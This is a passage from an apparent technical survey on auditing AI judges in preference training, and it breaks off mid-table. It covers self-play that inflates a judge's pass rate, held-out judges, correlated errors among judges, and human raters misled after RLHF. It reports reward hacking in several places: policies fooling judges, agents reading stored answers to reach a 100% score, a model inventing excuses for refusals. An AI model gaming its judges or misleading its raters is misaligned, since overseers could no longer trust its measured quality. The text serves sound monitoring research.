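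The formula also implies that the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers, because neither error rate can be below zero or above one. When Zhou let the policy reason, accuracy before training was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.086 to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the policy started at 89% accuracy, the gap was slightly negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

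A monitor should plot the error rates as well as the gap, because the gap can grow without any exploitation. Suppose a judge always accepts half of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the gap rises from 6 to 17 points, although the judge is no easier to fool. In Zhou's runs, accuracy was flat and the false positive rate rose, which points to exploitation.

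### Tracing the cause

The policy was also the judge, so a more lenient judge could have produced the same rise. Zhou therefore had the original, frozen judge score the new answers on a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterward, so the answers had changed in a way that fooled even a fixed judge. The accepted wrong answers were neatly structured but had bad arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than before, which rules out padding as the explanation.

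Zhou also repeated the training with the same algorithm and data but replaced the judge's reward with the exact-match check. The gap moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, rather than DPO itself.

The errors fooled other judges too. This table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, using the seed with the mildest effect:

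| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The evidence of transfer is weakest for Llama. It lost almost all of its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but more than half of that loss came from rejecting more correct answers. The evidence is clearer for Gemma and the larger Qwen models.

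The last row is a strict ensemble that accepts an answer only if all three judges do. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. It actually accepted 55%, barely better than Llama alone, and the average over three seeds was 65%. In three runs that trained against this ensemble, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

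### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer when unsure did not help much. After self-play, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only a match. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Both figures come from the 128-question subset, where about 90 answers were wrong, so 1.2% is roughly one answer.

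The full test set gives stronger support. The judge solved each problem there without seeing the policy's answer, and after self-play it accepted 1.0% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When used as the training reward, this procedure accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds, but accuracy did not improve.

The judge, Qwen3-4B, in effect produced its own answer key, which it could do because it solves about 93% of the problems when it works them out. The same model, used as the policy with its reasoning turned off, solved about 20%. Few real training runs have such a large ability gap between judge and policy.

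The approach can fail when the judge cannot do the task. In a programming test, Zhou had a judge choose the best of 16 programs and compared its pass rate with unit test results. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own solution first, the gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 because most of its solutions were wrong.

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs, and accuracy did not change significantly. The other two runs showed no inflation. When the reward came from a Qwen3-4B judge that solved each problem before grading the answer, none of three runs showed inflation. That judge could also write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so extra computation may explain part of the difference.

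### From single verdicts to comparisons

Zhou is the study's only author, the largest model has 14 billion parameters, and the main result depends on suppressed reasoning. The study is good evidence that self-play can exploit a judge, but its judge accepted or rejected answers one at a time, so it did not test whether a head-to-head win rate stays at one half.

The pass rates give a win rate, assuming that an accepted answer beats a rejected one and that two answers with the same verdict tie. The win-rate formula from the G/B example then applies, with pass rates in place of the shares of B responses. The trained policy would score 61.1% against the starting policy under the training judge and just under 50% under the answer key. But a policy trained on comparisons might have found different weaknesses in the judge.

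A pairwise judge needs a slightly different audit. The monitor can have the judge compare pairs of answers from the current policy, then look only at pairs with one right answer and one wrong answer. Suppose each answer has an 80% chance of being right. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 320 will have exactly one right answer. If the judge picks the wrong answer in 32 of these pairs early in training and in 96 later, its error rate has risen from 10% to 30%, while the policy's win rate against itself is 50% both times. Above a 50% error rate, the judge's verdicts on these pairs favor wrong answers overall.

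An answer key gives only right-or-wrong verdicts on a sample of prompts. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, avoided both limits with a toy world that has only 4,096 possible outputs, each with a known quality score, so average quality can be calculated exactly. The judge kept training on the policy's outputs. Average quality rose in the first round and then almost stopped rising, while the judge's score for the policy kept climbing.

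The final average quality was 1.59 with the moving judge and 1.61 with a frozen one. The frozen judge's ranking of all 4,096 outputs correlated at 0.72 with their true ranking, compared with 0.45 for the moving judge. So a better ranking over all possible outputs barely improved the policy's quality. Sarr used tiny networks and five seeds, and the toy contains no language, so the numbers themselves should not carry over to real models.

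### Tasks without an answer key

Most preference training uses open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice or an essay, but a monitor can mix in questions whose answers are easy to check. Wang and colleagues wrote about 300 prompts about studies, laws, novels and companies that do not exist, where the honest answer is that the model cannot verify the item. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions, both plainly and in versions that suggested a right or wrong answer. A language model labeled the responses, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

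The trained policies behaved very differently depending on which proxy had judged them:

| Policy | Training judge | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before RL) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen proxy | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama proxy | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none (before RL) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen proxy | 10% | 100% |
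| Llama | Llama proxy | 98% | 30% |

With the Llama proxy, both policies mostly stopped answering the factual questions and often explained how to look something up instead. A monitor who checked only for invented details would conclude that the proxy had made them much more honest.

A clean result on one probe can mislead because the probe covers only the behavior it tests. The policies' tendency to agree with suggested wrong answers barely changed in any of the runs, so a monitor who used only this probe would have found no drift. Neither proxy scored agreement higher, so the policies had no incentive to agree more.

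Probes can also be too easy. If the policy answers 95% of the checkable questions correctly, the gap on them cannot exceed 5 points, even if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The open-ended prompts may leave far more room for errors.

To test the judge directly, the monitor can plant an error in a good answer, such as a changed figure or a false citation, and ask the judge to choose between the two versions. Wang and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from the policies' answers and scored them again. For the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in unsupported reward, compared with at most 4% under the Llama proxy. The monitor should edit current answers, because formatting had not yet contributed to the growth at step 100. Even then, the test covers only the mistakes that the monitor thought to plant.

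A different kind of planted case can reveal a leaked answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated systems that rewrote prompts to raise an evaluation score. In one instance, agents had read stored answers, and the reported pass rate was 100% when the true rate was 68%. Wahi added "canary" cases that a system could pass only by cheating, so a perfect score would reveal the cheating.

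The answer key may be wrong. In another of Wahi's cases, the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match a corrupted label. A few bad labels do less harm in an audit that stays out of training, because they shift the measured gap but do not change what the policy learns. The monitor should still read a sample of the answers where the judge's verdict differs from the key.

For the remaining prompts, the monitor can use a stronger gold judge, usually on a random sample of answers to limit the cost. Wang and colleagues used gold scores as part of the training reward and found that, per audit, checking random answers improved the policy about as much as checking the most suspicious ones. Their rule for choosing suspicious answers was meant to select 5% of answers, but it selected 8.2% as the policy changed. Gold scores are no longer a neutral measure once they affect training, so Wang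 and colleagues used separate judges to evaluate these runs.

Checkable prompts can also miss the fault that open-ended training encourages, because an exact-match check grades only the final answer. Suppose a policy solves as many math problems as before but adds three paragraphs of filler to every response. Its accuracy stays the same, and if the judge accepts the same answers as before, so does the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that accuracy.

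## Using a judge that took no part in training

Many open-ended prompts have no answer key, and a monitor may not have a judge accurate enough to treat as ground truth. A *held-out judge* is easier to find because it is an ordinary judge model, with faults of its own, that the developers don't use in training. If the policy improves according to the training judge but not the held-out judge, the gain may come from the training judge's blind spots.

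### What makes a judge held out

A held-out judge meets three conditions:

1. It supplies no rewards. Neither the policy nor the training judge learns from its verdicts.
2. It supplies no training data. It doesn't write example answers for the policy or select the answers that the policy learns from.
3. It guides no choices. Nobody uses its verdicts to pick a checkpoint, a learning rate or a stopping point.

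Developers can break the rule about choices without noticing, because picking a setting doesn't feel like training. In the SPPO experiments, Wu and colleagues used PairRM, the training judge, to guide their choice of settings. They tuned the DPO and IPO models the same way to keep the comparison fair, so all three searches favored settings that suited PairRM.

An outside judge would lose its independence in the same way. If Wu and colleagues had used GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts to tune their models, AlpacaEval 2.0 would no longer have been an independent test, even if no policy had been trained on those verdicts.

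Choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate also inflates that win rate through chance alone. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and a judge makes 500 comparisons for each, using a separate set of prompts each time. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the highest of the ten will on average be 3.4 points too high. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this excess, but not the effect of the judge's biases, which may have helped that checkpoint win.

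### The Nash-MD summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues compared 14 policies that summarize Reddit posts, using two judges. The training judge was a preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on people's comparisons. The other judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, which they prompted to pick the better of two summaries.

One policy trained by pure self-play. Several trained with Nash-MD, where the opponent is a mixture of the current and starting policies, and a "best response" policy trained only against the frozen starting policy. The RLHF policy learned from a separate reward model. The table gives the win rate of the first policy in each pair:

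| Comparison | Training preference | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play against itself | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Self-play against the starting policy | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Self-play against RLHF | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD (starting policy's weight 1/8) against RLHF | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD (same weight) against self-play | 54.7% | 59.2% |
| Best response against the starting policy | 93.3% | 94.3% |

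The first two rows show no sign of disagreement between the judges. Against RLHF, however, the self-play policy has a large lead under the training preference but no clear lead under PaLM 2. The PaLM 2 figure is consistent with an even match, since its 95% interval extends at most 2.3 points either way.

The training column is not a plain win rate, because it includes the penalty for moving away from the starting policy μ:

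P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π‖μ) + τ · KL(π′‖μ)

This penalty is too small to explain the gap of about 25 points between the judges. The starting policy has no penalty, so the self-play policy's score of 98.1% against it is a win rate minus the self-play policy's penalty. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so that penalty is at most 1.9 points. The RLHF policy scores 97.5% against the starting policy, so its penalty is at most 2.5 points. Without the penalties, self-play's win rate against RLHF would be between 71.6% and 76.0%, apart from sampling error.

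The result suggests that the training judge overstated self-play's advantage over a policy that had learned from a different model. It doesn't show that self-play made the summaries worse, since PaLM 2 strongly preferred them to the starting policy's. All 12 policies that trained on the preference model did worse against RLHF under PaLM 2 than under the training preference. Nine of them scored above 50% under the training preference, compared with five under PaLM 2, and only two of those five were clearly above 50%.

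Some conclusions stayed the same under the held-out judge. The Nash-MD policy in the table beat all the others under both judges, although its lead over RLHF was smaller under the held-out one.

Munos and colleagues suggest that the best-response policy may have engaged in "preference hacking" by fitting the training judge's preferences against one particular opponent. The table gives little support for this. Exploitation should have produced a high score against the starting policy under the training judge and a lower one under PaLM 2, but the two scores are almost equal. Under the training judge, the best-response policy also scored lowest of all the trained policies against the starting policy, even though it had trained specifically against that opponent. Poor optimization is at least as good an explanation.

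PaLM 2 is a substitute for human judges here, so some of the disagreement may come from PaLM 2's errors. Munos and colleagues tried several penalty weights and do not say which judge they used to choose among them. If they used PaLM 2, it was not fully held out.

### Testing whether the training judge is still useful

A held-out judge can also test the training judge on the policy's current answers. Wu and colleagues had PairRM pick the best of 16 answers from the final SPPO model, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the picks. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.5% to 32.1%. They concluded that SPPO had not over-optimized against PairRM.

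That conclusion is too strong, because the test cannot detect a flaw that all 16 answers share or a bias common to both judges. It does show that PairRM can still pick out answers that GPT-4 Turbo prefers. The same procedure also raised the score of Snorkel's DPO model from 26.4% to 30.0%, even though that model's answers were much longer than SPPO's. Wu and colleagues report no such test for their IPO models, which showed the clearest signs of exploitation.

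### Why independence matters more than strength

A held-out judge can detect drift only where its errors differ from the training judge's. In the G/B example, the training judge always prefers a blind-spot response (B) to a good one (G), and the policy's share of B responses rises from 5% to 95.5%. Suppose a held-out judge also prefers B on a share c of the prompts, and prefers G on the rest. It gives the final policy this win rate against the starting policy:

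c · 95.3% + (1 − c) · 4.7%

| Share of prompts where both judges accept B | Final policy's win rate under the held-out judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 73% |
| 100% | 95.3% |

If the held-out judge shares the training judge's blind spot on half the prompts, its results show no change. If it shares the blind spot on more than half, the decline looks like an improvement, and both judges give the same wrong answer.

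A more accurate judge can therefore be less useful. Suppose the training judge's blind spot affects 10% of all prompts. Judge X is right on 95% of prompts, but all its errors fall within that 10%, so it shares half the blind spot. Judge Y is right on only 80%, but its errors are spread evenly, so it shares only a fifth of it. On the affected prompts, judge X gives the final policy a win rate of 50% and judge Y gives it 23%. Judge Y reveals the drift, although it makes four times as many errors overall.

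The monitor can estimate c from prompts with known answers. Among pairs of the policy's current answers where the training judge picks the wrong one, c is the share where the held-out judge also picks it. With 100 such pairs, the 95% interval is about 10 points either way. As in the earlier audits, the answers need to be current, because in Zhou's math experiment judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after self-play.

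### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models would be expected to agree more often than chance because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but their errors are clearly not independent.

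More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 points. The regression predicts about 13.5 points more agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, shared origins mattered more than accuracy. Having the same developer and base architecture added about 14 points in total, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5.

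Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Three papers from 2026 measure shared errors within panels of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a classification task, *SynthAVE* (2026) uses product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is

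n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding similar judges soon stops helping. The last column gives that limit:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

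The averages may understate the problem for a monitor. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If training moves a policy toward answers of that kind, every judge on the panel will approve them.

Requiring a judge from a different model family is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

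Studies of other tasks find even closer agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of that correlation may come from surprising events, which make most forecasters wrong at once. Neither study tested the models as judges of preferences.

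### When the judge also helped to teach the model

A judge can favor a policy that learned from the judge's own writing or from a related model's, an effect called *preference leakage*. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and others (2026), who measured an average leakage score of about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the result. The score was about 3–9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so a monitor cannot simply subtract them from a win rate.

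Tsai and colleagues' own study of Direct Nash Optimization has such a connection, because GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge. Over three rounds of training, the length-corrected win rate of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. The raw win rate rose from 35.5% to 48.3%. That is a gain of about five standard errors, so noise in the test is an unlikely explanation, but GPT-4o's three roles still limit what the result means.

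In Tsai and colleagues' Llama and Mistral runs, the winning answer came from GPT-4o in 23% to 67% of the training pairs in each round. The policy therefore had many chances to learn GPT-4o's style as well as better content. In a separate setup, they trained Llama with and without GPT-4o's example answers. Removing the examples lowered the final length-corrected win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%. The examples may have taught the model something useful, or GPT-4o may prefer answers that resemble its own. GPT-4o's verdicts alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict the drop.

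The runs with open-model ratings, described earlier, don't settle the question either. When Llama 3.1 70B did the rating, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 8.4 points instead of 13.6. The smaller gain could mean that GPT-4o gives better ratings or that it favors a model it helped to train. Tsai and colleagues also did not record which model wrote the example answers in the open-model runs, and GPT-4o still judged the final test.

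Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates and kept the better one after the first round. The choice changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. They acknowledge that the reported results would be too optimistic if the same evaluation guided this choice.

The trained model also scored above Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 41.4% on the same test. The larger model had not gone through this training with GPT-4o, so the comparison may favor the smaller one. Tsai and colleagues treat it as a benchmark result under one protocol and do not claim that the smaller model is better. The evidence supports only the claim that GPT-4o came to prefer the trained model's answers more often. The researchers call for a judge from outside the GPT family, among other checks, to learn how much of the gain reflects better answers.

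### Choosing and using held-out judges

A good outside judge comes from a different model family than the training judge and learned from different preference data. Even judges from separate families may have learned the same errors if they trained on the same comparisons. Giving the training judge a new prompt is a weak substitute, since *SynthAVE* finds that a new prompt adds little compared with a new family. Wahi rewrote one judge's instructions over six rounds, and the judge's agreement with the reference scores stopped improving.

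Each judge should receive every pair in both orders, or in a random order if the budget allows only one verdict per pair. Tsai and colleagues always placed GPT-4o's example answer last when GPT-4o rated the candidates, so any position bias would have consistently helped or consistently hurt that answer. In the PaLM 2 test, as Munos and colleagues describe it, one policy's summary always came first, so a position bias could have raised or lowered the 48.9%.

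The monitor should report both raw and length-corrected win rates, because they can lead to different conclusions. When Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's example answers, the corrected win rate fell by 6.9 points but the raw rate by only 0.9. The correction comes from a statistical model, which may be unreliable for unusually long answers. The average answer from Tsai and colleagues' Mistral model grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, and they had not checked the correction at such lengths. It would also help to compare only answers of similar length, for example within 10% of each other. This leaves out many pairs when the policy has become much wordier, so it should supplement the full comparison.

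If the budget allows several judges, each should have its own line on the plot and its own rating scale. Averaging the two results for self-play against RLHF would give 61.5% and hide the judges' disagreement. A majority vote can also do worse than a single good judge when the judges make the same errors. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

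A judge stops being held out once its verdicts have influenced a decision about the run. If a team stops training because a held-out judge's win rate has fallen, the decision may be a good one, but that judge can no longer assess the chosen checkpoint independently. Written feedback can have the same effect. In Wahi's system, a model rewrites prompts using the grader's objections to earlier attempts, and he warns that such a loop can end up fitting the grader rather than the task.

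The team should therefore record every decision that a judge influenced and keep at least one other judge unused until the final evaluation. When a monitoring judge needs replacing, the team can use the new one to score the stored answers from every checkpoint. This gives a complete set of scores from a judge that had no influence on the run.

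## Using human judges

Many training judges learned from people's verdicts, so asking people directly is a natural way to settle a disagreement between judge models. A person can look up a source, run a program or object to a fault that the instructions don't list. But people also skim and believe mistakes that are stated confidently, and a policy trained to score well with a judge that learned from their verdicts may win their approval for the same bad reasons.

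### Running a blind comparison

The setup is the frozen-opponent test with people in place of the judge model:

1. Draw prompts at random from the set kept out of training.
2. Remove model names, and put the checkpoint's answer on the left or right at random.
3. Let raters choose a winner or a tie and give a short reason. Ask separately whether each answer is correct.
4. Give raters the sources or tools they need to check the answers, and enough time to use them.
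5. Have a second person judge some of the pairs, and show a few pairs to the same person twice, with the sides swapped.
6. Mix answers from several checkpoints in each session.

The separate question in step 3 shows whether a rater preferred an answer because of its content or despite it. Step 6 matters because raters' standards can change over a long run. If they judge early checkpoints in March and late ones in May, a change in their standards could look like a change in the policy.

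The repeated pairs in step 5 measure agreement, part of which is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each choose the left answer 40% of the time, the right answer 40% and a tie 20%. If they guessed at those rates, they would agree on 36% of pairs. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is 0.34/0.64, or about 0.53. A low kappa can mean that raters are careless or that their tastes differ. Raters who change which answer they prefer when the two answers swap sides are probably guessing. If each rater is consistent but they disagree with each other, their tastes differ.

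By the earlier formula, about 200 verdicts are enough to tell a 40% win rate from an even match.

### What people notice and what they miss

Human judges are most useful for catching faults that the judge model doesn't check for. Liu and colleagues, for example, read answers that the gold judge had rated highly and found that their policy had invented excuses for refusing requests.

People judge answers less reliably when a wrong answer is persuasive and they cannot check it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write two kinds of reply to a user who believed the misconception, one explaining the mistake and the other arguing convincingly that the user was right. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the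 misconception was harder. The preference model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It preferred the false reply to the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time across all of them.

This was a severe test, because a preference model had picked each false reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. The raters also didn't hold the misconception themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people like having their own mistakes confirmed.

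More recent work suggests that the general taste for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed less from the share in which it agreed more. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries:

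| Dataset | All comparisons | False claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. The last column is more worrying for a monitor who recruits raters the way Chatbot Arena does. Because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, the table can't show how much of the contrast comes from the raters and their instructions. A monitor can test their own raters by including prompts with a false premise and reporting those verdicts separately.

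### The 2024 experiment on misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training of a model could make people worse at spotting its errors. The study used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every unit test for the problem (about 34 per problem on average).

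The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained with conventional RLHF, without self-play. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on this type of argument, and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, the models were rewarded for passing the two easiest unit tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of the raters knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after its training. Wen and colleagues had trained a larger group on ten practice items and dropped anyone who was careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. The raters also earned more for correct verdicts.

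| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up doing worse than a coin flip. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results are not just due to a different mix of questions.

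Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the programmers' first test, while some wrong programs from after training passed all of their tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the resulting models misled people much less often.

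The evidence that this happens under *ordinary* training has since weakened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs probably caused much of the effect. During QuALITY training, the code cut the passages so short that the model usually could not find the answer, and the reward model did not see the passage at all. The model could therefore do little except guess and sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward model, accuracy rose along with the reward. The original team replied that shortened inputs are common and that leaving out the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it.

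The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups with corrections. The human measurements therefore still show that experienced people, working blind and for a bonus, can accept more wrong answers after a model trains against a poor imitation of their judgment. They are weak evidence about how often this happens in a well-built training run. For monitoring, the fact that it can happen matters more than how often it does, because a training judge with a blind spot is also a poor imitation of human judgment. A monitor should measure the raters' own false-positive rate at each checkpoint by mixing in questions with known answers.

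### Quick raters, experts and tools

Crowdworkers are cheap, but their verdicts can be noisier than those of the model they are supposed to check. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how people and language models labeled texts. The language models agreed with the study's human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less.

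Asking raters how skilled they are is a poor way to select them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people interpret the word "they". Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and the other crowdworkers were right 69.0% of the time. A group of local students reached 80.8%. Practice items with known answers, like those Wen and colleagues used, are a better test of skill.

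Experts can also apply a stricter standard than crowdworkers. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that, in one set of supportive conversations, crowdworkers said that half strongly conveyed an understanding of the other person, while experts said that only a fifth did. If a policy learns to imitate the superficial signs of sympathy, experts would probably notice before crowdworkers do.

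Sending every item to an expert would be wasteful. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabeled 120 comments that a crowd had checked for anti-immigrant content. The expert agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the comments where the crowd was unanimous, but on only 71.8% of those where it was split. A monitor could send an expert all the split items and a random sample of the unanimous ones. The random sample could reveal mistakes that the whole crowd shares.

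Experts disagree too. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their kappas were 0.80 for what the study calls "soothe", 0.69 for "reframe" and 0.40 for "endorse". With so few replies, the 95% interval for "endorse" runs from 0.04 to 0.64. A single expert's verdict is a weak standard when experts agree that little.

It is less clear how much extra time and better tools help. The QuALITY answer key comes from three to five people working without a time limit, while the three-minute raters were wrong on more than 40% of the model's answers before RLHF. But those raters were also reading the model's arguments, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so time may not explain the whole difference. The programmers could run the code and still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, because their tests were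 too simple. A monitor can measure the effect directly by giving a random tenth of the pairs to raters with no time limit and full access to sources. If their verdicts differ systematically from those of the time-limited raters, the time-limited verdicts need correcting or replacing.

### Stretching a small human sample

Careful human verdicts are expensive, but a monitor can combine a few of them with many cheap ones from a judge model. In *prediction-powered inference*, the judge model compares every pair and people compare a random subset. The monitor then uses the average difference between the human and model verdicts on that subset to correct the judge model's average over all pairs.

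Let f be the model's verdict on a pair and y the human one, with 1 for a checkpoint win and 0 for a loss. If the model judges N pairs and people judge n of them, the estimated human win rate is

θ̂ = (average of f over all N pairs) − (average of f − y over the n human-judged pairs)

If the model overrates the checkpoint by 8 points on average, the second term removes about 8 points. This works even if the model is inaccurate, but the subset has to be random, because a correction measured only on suspicious pairs would not apply to the rest.

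The variance is

Var(θ̂) = Var(y)/N + (1/n − 1/N) · Var(f − y)

The first term is the variance the monitor would have if people judged every pair. The second is the cost of having measured the correction on only n pairs, and it disappears when n = N. (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for two separate samples, Var(f)/N + Var(f − y)/n.)

Suppose a judge model compares 2,000 pairs and the checkpoint wins 1,240, or 62%. People judge 200 of these pairs, with coin flips to settle ties:

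| | Human: checkpoint wins | Human: checkpoint loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: checkpoint wins** | 102 | 20 |
| **Model: checkpoint loses** | 4 | 74 |

On this subset the model gives the checkpoint 61% and people give it 53%, so the correction is 8 points and the estimate is 62% − 8% = 54%. The two disagree on 12% of the pairs, and the variance of the difference is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. Then

Var(θ̂) = 0.2484/2,000 + (1/200 − 1/2,000) · 0.1136 = 0.000635

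The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 2.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 59%. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 53% with a standard error of 3.5 points, and it would take about 390 human verdicts to match the precision of the combined estimate. The model's verdicts alone would give an interval of about 60% to 64%, which is narrow but too high.

The saving depends on how often the model agrees with people. Near a 50% win rate, Var(y) is about 0.25, so a model that disagrees with people on a quarter of the pairs saves almost nothing. A refinement called PPI++ limits the harm from a weak judge by giving the model's verdicts an adjustable weight λ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in this form:

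θ̂ = (human average) + λ · (model's average overall − model's average on the human-judged pairs)

With λ = 0 the estimate does not use the model, and with λ = 1 it is the same as before. In this example, the variance is lowest when λ is about 0.78, which gives an estimate of 53.8% with a standard error of 2.4 points.

Both methods estimate the verdict these particular raters would give. If the raters miss the same flaws as the judge, the correction will not remove the resulting error.

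### Why an old correction hides drift

Although human verdicts are the expensive part, the correction can't be measured just once, early in the run, and subtracted at every later checkpoint. Drift changes how often the judge is wrong, so with an old correction the new errors would be counted as improvement.

The figures in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* show how large the mistake can be. Before self-play, the judge's pass rate was 50.7 points above the true accuracy of 20.9%. Suppose a monitor had measured that gap at the time, with careful people in place of the answer key, and kept using it as the correction:

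| Estimate of accuracy after self-play | Result |
|---|---|
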